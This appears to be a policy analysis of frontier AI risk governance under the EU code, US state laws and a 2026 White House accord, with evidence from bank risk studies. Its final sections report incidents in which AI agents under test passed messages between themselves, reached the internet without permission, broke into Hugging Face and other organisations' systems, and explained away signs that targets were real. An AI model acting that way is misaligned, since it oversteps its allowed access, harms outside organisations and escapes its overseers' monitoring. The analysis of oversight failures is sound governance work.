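Critics who find the code too weak focus on the discretion it leaves to companies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office enforces definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. Companies choose what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena says that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. That is slightly too harsh on the code, because signatories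 must keep track of their key decisions and hand over the information on request, although the office has to know what to ask for. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices to make them visible without dictating them.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the same problem in tests for biological risk. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so regulators struggle to compare the tests. Companies also pay less attention to special arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which can change how dangerous a model is. The code also leaves room for the discretionary wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised in companies' frameworks, since many of its measures depend on what is "appropriate".

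Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The claim that it goes beyond the Act has some merit for Commitment 8, because Article 55 doesn't mention board committees or risk officers. But a company may refuse the code and show in some other way that it manages its risks. The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that xAI supported the safety chapter but criticised other requirements as harmful to innovation and the copyright rules as overreach.

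Following the code takes considerable work. For most risks, it suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for each evaluation. That is about a quarter of the usual interval between a developer's major releases, although teams can test for several risks at once. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies.

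The chairs who led the drafting also worry about the burden. In a statement that accompanies the chapter on the Future of Life Institute's site, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warn that the limit of 10^25 operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. They want the Commission to raise the limit or give companies a quick way to show that their model doesn't belong in the category.

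The two sides mostly criticise different things. The code has strict process requirements but allows companies leeway on the level of risk, so a company can spend a lot of money complying and still accept more risk than the public would.

### Who has signed?

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright.

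Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not signed. Meta is therefore the only one of the six developers compared in the previous section that has not accepted Commitments 4 and 8.

Companies that don't sign still have to obey the act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells them to demonstrate compliance by other means, and according to GovAI, the Commission uses the code to help judge those alternatives. Meta could therefore face questions about its risk criteria and its board even though it didn't sign.

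### What can the AI Office enforce at the end of 2026?

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a company to correct problems. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The fines are for breaking the act or obstructing the office, not for breaking the code, but a signatory that ignored the code would undermine its main evidence that it complies with the act.

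The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The July break-in showed how much the office depends on companies to report incidents. 高 (2026), in the Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,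 concludes that the act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not cover future ones. The office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the code's chairs had recommended.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. By October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A small team can check whether a company has a risk committee and a chief risk officer. Checking whether the company's risk tiers and safety margins are strict enough will be much harder, and the code leaves those parts most open.

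The EU amended the act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. It delayed the separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some medical and hiring systems, until December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU safety laws cover. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity", which could have extended the code to companies that hadn't signed it. The Commission will need another legal route if it wants to require every developer to have a risk committee or a stated limit on risk.

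## What do US state laws and the White House accord require?

In the United States, AI developers' legal duties come mainly from state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put most of their duties on the largest developers and leave the important choices to those developers. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. It goes further on boards than the state laws do, but nobody can enforce it.

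### Whom the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, both use the same two figures and take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register in Illinois from the start of 2027, but they don't have to publish a framework there until 2028.

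In each state, a large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, and three of them bear on the gaps that critics found in NIST's profile:

- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- how it reviews the test results and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, or to use it extensively inside the company
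- the internal governance practices that ensure the company does all this

A company with less revenue has lighter duties, even if its model is just as capable. It must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework. The fifty-person laboratory with a dangerous model would therefore be exempt from the most important duty. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might need to legislate again.

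The hospital with the summarising tool has no duties under these laws, but its supplier might. If so, the supplier would have to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The medical director could then check whether those uses include summarising patient records.

### Do the laws limit how much risk a developer may take?

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI uses similar figures in the newer of its two frameworks. The definition sets a threshold for severity but not for likelihood, so lawyers could argue over whether a one in 10,000 chance is "material".

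The figures also determine only which risks the framework must cover. A developer can therefore release a model that poses a catastrophic risk without breaking any of these laws, as long as it follows its own framework and describes the risk honestly. Companies that sign the EU code, by contrast, commit to going ahead only if they have judged the risk acceptable.

The definition is also narrow because it requires the model to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a gang closely supervised a model while using it to cut off a city's electricity, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how many people died.

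New York came closest to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts could have defined it over time, as they have with negligence. The amendment repealed that version before it took effect and replaced it with text close to California's.

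| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The developer chooses them | The developer chooses them and must describe them "in detail" | The developer chooses them |
| Limit on risk | None | None | None |
| Responsible executive | None | None, only contact persons | None, but auditors must assess the role of "senior personnel" |
| Directors | See staff warnings every quarter | No duty | See staff warnings every quarter |
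| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What happens when a company breaks its own rules?

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment, but the laws now allow a state's attorney general to sue it.

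Suppose the chemistry company commits in its framework not to release a model unless the filter stops at least 75% of attempts to get help with a nerve agent. Its chemists find that the filter stops only 70%, and the company releases the model anyway. It has broken its own framework and therefore the law. If the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the attorney general would have to prove that a 70% filter was inappropriate, which is much harder.

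So a company that makes precise promises takes a larger legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Developers' frameworks already had few numbers and many words like "may", and the laws could make them vaguer still. A lawyer advising the chemistry company might well suggest deleting the 75%.

New York has done the most to counter this. A developer there must describe in detail how it "handles" each subject, while in California and Illinois it must describe how it "approaches" them. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can issue regulations to implement it. It could use them to specify how much detail is enough, for example by requiring each threshold to name a test and a score. Setting the score itself would be harder, because the act lets developers choose their own thresholds.

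A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the California law had applied in 2025, Google DeepMind would have had to explain why it loosened its thresholds that year. But none of the states has to approve the justification, so the chemistry company could lower its minimum from 75% to 65%, cite competition as the reason, and comply with all three laws.

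The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that must publish a framework, while EU fines can reach 3% of turnover. A company that breaks its framework in several ways could be fined separately for each violation. Even so, the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the money.

### Officers and directors in the statutes

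California's law requires a developer to describe its internal governance practices, but not to name a risk owner, a chief risk officer or any other executive. The developer could describe a committee in which nobody is individually responsible.

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming a first, second and third contact person. The first is responsible for receiving the state's questions and could be a junior lawyer. The state will therefore know whom to call after an accident, but not who approved the model. In New York, a developer that operates without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

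Illinois's audit requirement goes a little further. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act doesn't define internal controls, and interprets "implementation" as putting the framework into practice. The wording is good because it covers an officer's authority as well as their appointment. An auditor could report that a chief risk officer has the title but no real authority.

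But nothing else in the act requires a developer to designate anyone. If the chemistry company had no such officer, the auditor would record that and the company would publish it, perhaps with redactions. The company would pay a penalty only if it had promised an officer in its framework. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, but no executive of the developer has to sign anything.

The California and Illinois laws mention directors only in their rules on internal reporting. A large developer must let staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers or violations anonymously within the company. Each month, it must tell the person who made a report what it is doing about it. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

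This gives boards a source of information that managers can't easily filter. If an engineer at the chemistry company reports that nobody on the testing team knew any chemistry, the directors will see that warning within about three months, whether or not the chief executive mentions it. The record could also matter in court in Delaware, where judges ask whether directors ignored warnings. But the duty depends on an engineer speaking up, and the company can meet it without a risk committee, a vote on the risk tolerance or any discussion of a release. New York's act has no equivalent.

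### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act.

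The auditor reports whether the company has substantially met the act's requirements on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

For the chemistry company, an auditor would check whether the filter had passed the required test before launch. The auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own rules, so the audit would catch a release at 70% when the framework requires 75%, but not a framework that requires only 40%. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same limit.

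The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. For security, the company may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for details of a nerve agent test, but without notes, an auditor will struggle to defend a critical finding months later. The law offers some protection by requiring auditors to describe their method and the information they reviewed, so outsiders can see if access was poor.

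### What should be added to California's law?

*Trust but Verify*, a November study for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), defends the general design of California's law. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose evidence, which governments can check and use to write better rules later. One author has since joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives companies' reports, so the team knows the system well, but not all its members are disinterested.

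The study identifies three things that California still needs to do:

- strengthen the network of people and organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research and sets off very rapid progress

Capable outside assessors would do the most to make California's law work. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of companies' own risk assessments, but the law gives it no power to test a model. Without such assessors, the state will mostly have to trust the companies.

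The second addresses a weakness in the text. The law counts an incident as critical if someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a developer loses control of it, but only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, would have to qualify under the remaining category, which requires the model to have deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably argue that bypassing a network restriction was not deception. Leaving out such near misses also makes it harder to set a risk threshold later.

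By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer in the state's AI law. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department doesn't have to consider how much risk those companies may take or who should be accountable for it.

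### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signing followed a series of incidents in which companies' models got into outside systems during tests.

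The White House accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the text closely. It then sets out four layers of controls and audits.

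| Layer | What the company agrees to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Company controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Which result would make the company stop |
| Internal team | Empower a team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team is independent of the people it checks |
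| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | How often, and who may read the findings |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee oversee the work, receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Whether the committee can halt a release |

The first layer includes the accord's firmest commitment, which is that companies will keep their models from breaking into technical systems or entering them in unintended ways. Taken literally, this allows no such incidents, which is stricter than setting a maximum probability. Like an airline's promise that its planes will not crash, it sets the right goal but doesn't specify how reliable each part must be.

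The second layer has one team both check the controls and make sure someone fixes the problems, two jobs that the Three Lines Model keeps apart. If the chemistry company's team helped redesign the filter in March, it could hardly judge it impartially in June. A company could avoid this by appointing two teams, which the accord does not prohibit.

The fourth layer gives critics of NIST's profile much of the board oversight they asked for. The committee is independent and hears directly from the internal and external auditors, so it doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's account. This layer changes less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety committees, than at the other four companies, whose 2025 frameworks had promised little or no such oversight. Meta accepted a committee even though it had refused to sign the EU code.

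### What the accord leaves out

The accord contains no risk threshold, so an auditor who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" has to measure them against a target the company chose. If the chemistry company intends its filter to stop 75% of attempts and it stops 70%, the filter fails. If the company had intended 60%, the same filter would pass and the committee would receive a clean report, although the model would be just as dangerous.

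The published accounts of the text also mention no named executive. The accord gives tasks to teams, auditors and a committee, but doesn't require any particular person to own a risk or approve a release. The six leaders signed personally, which the state laws don't require of anyone, but their signatures won't help much in identifying who made a bad decision about a model two years later.

Under the accord, the reports go to the board committee, and the published accounts describe no duty to publish them or send them to the government. The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but customers would have to take the company's word that an auditor was satisfied. Illinois's audit is better in this respect, since even a redacted report shows what the auditor examined.

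The accord also carries no penalty. Mascellino writes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that never set up a committee would break a promise to the president, which might have political consequences, but no court could order it to comply.

In the one-page accord, the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to agree on common thresholds, which would address the accord's largest omission. But they could also settle on whatever the least careful company already does, and the accord has no rule that favors either outcome.

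### The deadlines for December and January

The accord set no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. The White House published the dates on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (The list names SpaceX in place of xAI.)

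By 31 December 2026, each company is to have:

- formed an internal team to monitor model safety
- hired an external auditor
- announced a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls

Each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, it will also "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has announced a roadmap, and journalists can ask each company who its auditor is. But as Stan notes, the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on 30 December and still have no findings a year later.

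The dates also limit what the first committee meeting can achieve. If the chemistry company finishes its minimum standards on 29 January and the committee meets on 31 January, the directors can read the standards but can't learn much about whether anyone follows them. They could still ask why the minimum is 75% and refuse to accept the figure without a reason. Whether the minimum standards contain numbers will show a good deal about how the six companies understand the accord.

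### Supporters and critics

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord at the White House. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

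The accord drew some support from outside the industry and the administration. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The best argument for the accord is speed. All six companies accepted a board committee and an outside auditor in one day, and are to hire their auditors within about three months. Illinois is the first state to require an audit, but its requirement doesn't start until 2028. A voluntary standard is also easier to revise if the first version of an audit proves useless.

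Critics doubt that companies will hold themselves to the White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A Newsweek commentary, as summarised by Newsroom America, argues that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

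The record of earlier promises supports the critics. Several companies never published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and others later weakened theirs. Nothing in the accord would prevent a repeat. But six companies with a dated list of five tasks are much easier to monitor than a larger group with a loosely worded promise.

### How a voluntary promise could become binding

State law could give the accord some legal force. In all three states, the framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Standards that the leading developers agree on are obvious candidates for such practices. If the chemistry company wrote the four layers into its framework and then cancelled the audit, it would violate that framework, and an attorney general could seek a penalty.

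The three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tells the public its auditor found no problems, knowing that the auditor found several, could be liable even though both the audit and the statement were voluntary.

A company can avoid the first of these routes by keeping the accord out of its framework, and the second by staying silent. A state could prevent this by requiring companies to report on their progress under the accord. New York's office might be able to do so by regulation, because the act lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency.

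### Federal proposals

The signatories accept that the accord might not remain voluntary. Webindia123 quotes them as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Policymakers in Washington already had several proposals to choose from, but none had led to a mandatory review of new models when the accord was signed.

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a review of certain frontier models before their release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* explains. The review is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. The order still gives the government a way to look at a model early, which the accord does not.

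OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes part of it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. This would give developers one set of rules across the country. Like those state laws, however, the federal law would lack a risk threshold and a duty on boards unless Congress added them. A separate bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, was still a draft that month.

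None of these is a common scale of hazard levels that would require every developer to take the same precautions in response to the same test result. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on capability comes closest, but it would begin as an agreement between companies.

The administration's own plan focuses on removing state rules. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court. The White House (2026) has also proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which calls on Congress to override state laws, including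 those that regulate AI development. Congress had not enacted it as of July 2026.

Whether Congress overrides the state laws matters less than what it replaces them with. If it relied on the accord instead, developers' promises about auditors and committees would remain, but developers would lose their legal duty to publish a framework and follow it. Nobody outside a company would have a right to see its thresholds or to sue when it ignored them.

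Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate any federal rules that are substantially equivalent to or stricter than its own on incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits. Developers could then follow those rules instead of the state's. The accord doesn't qualify because it imposes no requirements. Even if Congress made all four layers compulsory, it would still have to add a duty to report incidents for the accord to qualify.

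## Is there evidence that these measures reduce risk?

The EU code, the Illinois audit and the White House accord are all based on the idea that written rules, responsible people and independent oversight make AI safer. The best test would compare the harm caused by developers that have these measures with the harm caused by those that don't. That would be very hard because there are few leading developers, they differ in many other ways, and the disasters that matter most haven't happened. The main evidence is therefore less direct, and consists of expert opinion, studies of similar arrangements in banks, and the companies' own reports on what went wrong when their models misbehaved in 2026.

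### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an April and May 2023 survey of experts on 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied (55.4%). The table shows the answers closest to the three gaps, with one testing measure for comparison.

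| Companies should | People asked | Agreed | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a model | 51 | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Have an internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 51.0% |
| Publish their views on AGI's risks, including how much risk they will take | 51 | 86.3% | 49.0% |
| Have a board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| Have a chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 50.0% |

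Respondents agreed with almost everything in the survey. Agreement averaged 85.2% across all 50 statements, so agreement on the risk officer and the board committee, though high, was slightly below average. For each of these measures, about one in ten of those asked answered "I don't know".

The researchers suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since people can more easily support the general idea of a risk committee than a specific committee with a defined veto. They also chose the experts themselves, probably favouring people they knew, and included few specialists from industries such as aviation. They did not ask respondents how much any measure would reduce risk. The leading companies did not yet appear to have any of these bodies or officers, so respondents were judging proposals with no track record in AI.

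### Risk officers and committees in banks

Banks have a track record to examine, because many appointed risk officers in the 1990s and 2000s, before the financial crisis tested them all at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk controls of 72 US banking groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent member who had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

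They measured tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks whose risk function scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis (a typical gap between a bank and the average) had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the next year, depending on the method. The average loss on the worst days was 4.7%, so a stronger risk function would have made a useful but modest improvement, reducing the loss to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

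It is hard to establish cause and effect. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer may add nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. But a bank could also become more cautious after a scare, then cut its risks and hire a powerful risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that this couldn't explain the whole result, though they acknowledge that the explanations are very difficult to separate.

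The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test because it required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to add a committee or an officer with banks that already had them, and banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it.

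Neither comparison showed that a committee or an officer reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, but the researchers couldn't attribute the fall to either measure.

The two studies may differ because an officer's power matters more than the post. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, on their broad definition, so the remaining differences lay in rank, pay and the committee's work. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) support this explanation in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Using data on up to 372 US banks, they found that those whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis. Balasubramanyan and colleagues, by contrast, could tell from company filings whether a bank had an officer, but not whether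 that person was skilled or whom they reported to.

The less encouraging explanation is that cautious banks appoint strong risk officers voluntarily, and that requiring other banks to do the same would not reduce their risk. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, the evidence gives little support to a rule that requires only that an AI company have a committee or an officer.

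There is less evidence on written limits. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks after regulators tightened their expectations, found that boards' use of risk appetite practices was strongly associated with both performance and tail risk, and that banks that adopted the practices performed significantly better. This finding may not apply to AI developers, because they can't check their estimate of the risk of a chemical attack until one happens, while a bank can check its trading losses against a limit every evening.

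Most of these studies also measure risk using the bank's own shares. A chief risk officer who protects shareholders from a crash does only part of the job that critics want done at AI companies, where the main worry is harm to people other than shareholders.

### Does naming senior managers work?

The UK's senior managers regime offers some evidence on individual responsibility. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reviewed the regulator's own rules. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*.

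These firms were answering their own supervisor, which gave them a reason to answer favourably. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that only 120 firms took part, fewer than 10% of about 1,500. Firms' opinions about behaviour also can't show whether the regime prevented losses or failures. The regulator found at least one drawback, a lack of diversity in recruitment.

Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) notes that the regulator sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision, and that enforcement cases take a long time. If so, much of the benefit comes from having a supervisor who knows which manager to question and questions them regularly. An AI company that names a risk owner in its framework would get much less of that benefit in a state where no official supervises it.

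It is also unclear how individual and collective responsibility interact. The regulator held that they complement each other if firms approach them correctly. But Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability* points out that the regulator also planned to seek further views on whether they reinforce each other. A director who knows that one executive will take the blame might watch that executive more closely or less closely.

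### What went wrong in the tests of 2026

In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems. The companies' reports allow a rough check of whether better governance would have helped.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces July's break-in at Hugging Face back to May. During training, agents working on separate tasks found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither for many of those tasks. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused a software failure, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff repaired the software and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had found another way to reach the internet, and they then broke into Hugging Face.

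OpenAI had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company didn't know about the break-in for about a week. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found that the intruders were its own agents.

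*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simpler fault. An outside partner had built exercises in which Claude was supposed to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the partner, and neither side had noticed. Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic reached had not detected it. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed from January until August.

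In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not predicted misbehaviour this severe.

### Which failures could governance have prevented?

The table matches each main failure with the measure that seems most likely to have helped. These judgements benefit from hindsight, and the companies might disagree with some of them.

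| Failure | Company | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used software flaws that nobody knew about | OpenAI | None of the three measures |
| The monitoring software did not cover the tests | OpenAI | A capability threshold that makes monitoring compulsory |
| A warning in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July | OpenAI | A named owner |
| Nobody confirmed that the exercises were offline | Anthropic and its partner | A named owner |
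| Reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks | Anthropic | Internal audit, reporting to a board committee |
| Checks before release missed how reckless the models could be | Anthropic | None of the three measures |

OpenAI has since introduced a threshold tied to a specific safeguard. It requires monitoring in all training and tests where models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is good evidence for this kind of threshold, although OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring techniques using lessons from the incident.

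Developers run hacking tests partly to find out what a model can do, so a threshold that depends on the results can't protect anyone during the first test. To cover that test, a developer would have to assume that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor until testing shows otherwise.

A threshold for releases would not have applied to the research model behind the break-in. One of OpenAI's two frameworks did cover models used only inside the company in some cases. However, that framework counts harm as severe only if it is far greater than anything that happened. Stopping the tests under a risk threshold would have required a credible estimate of the chance that an escape would cause a much larger disaster.

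The case for a named owner is stronger. If one person at OpenAI had owned the risk of models escaping from tests, the team that saw the messages in May would have known whom to tell, and that person could have refused to restart the tests in July. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The owner could still have misread the signs. At Anthropic, the owner would have had the easier task of confirming before each exercise that the connection was closed. Anthropic now asks partners to make this check every time (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

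Even that check has limits. Anthropic mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

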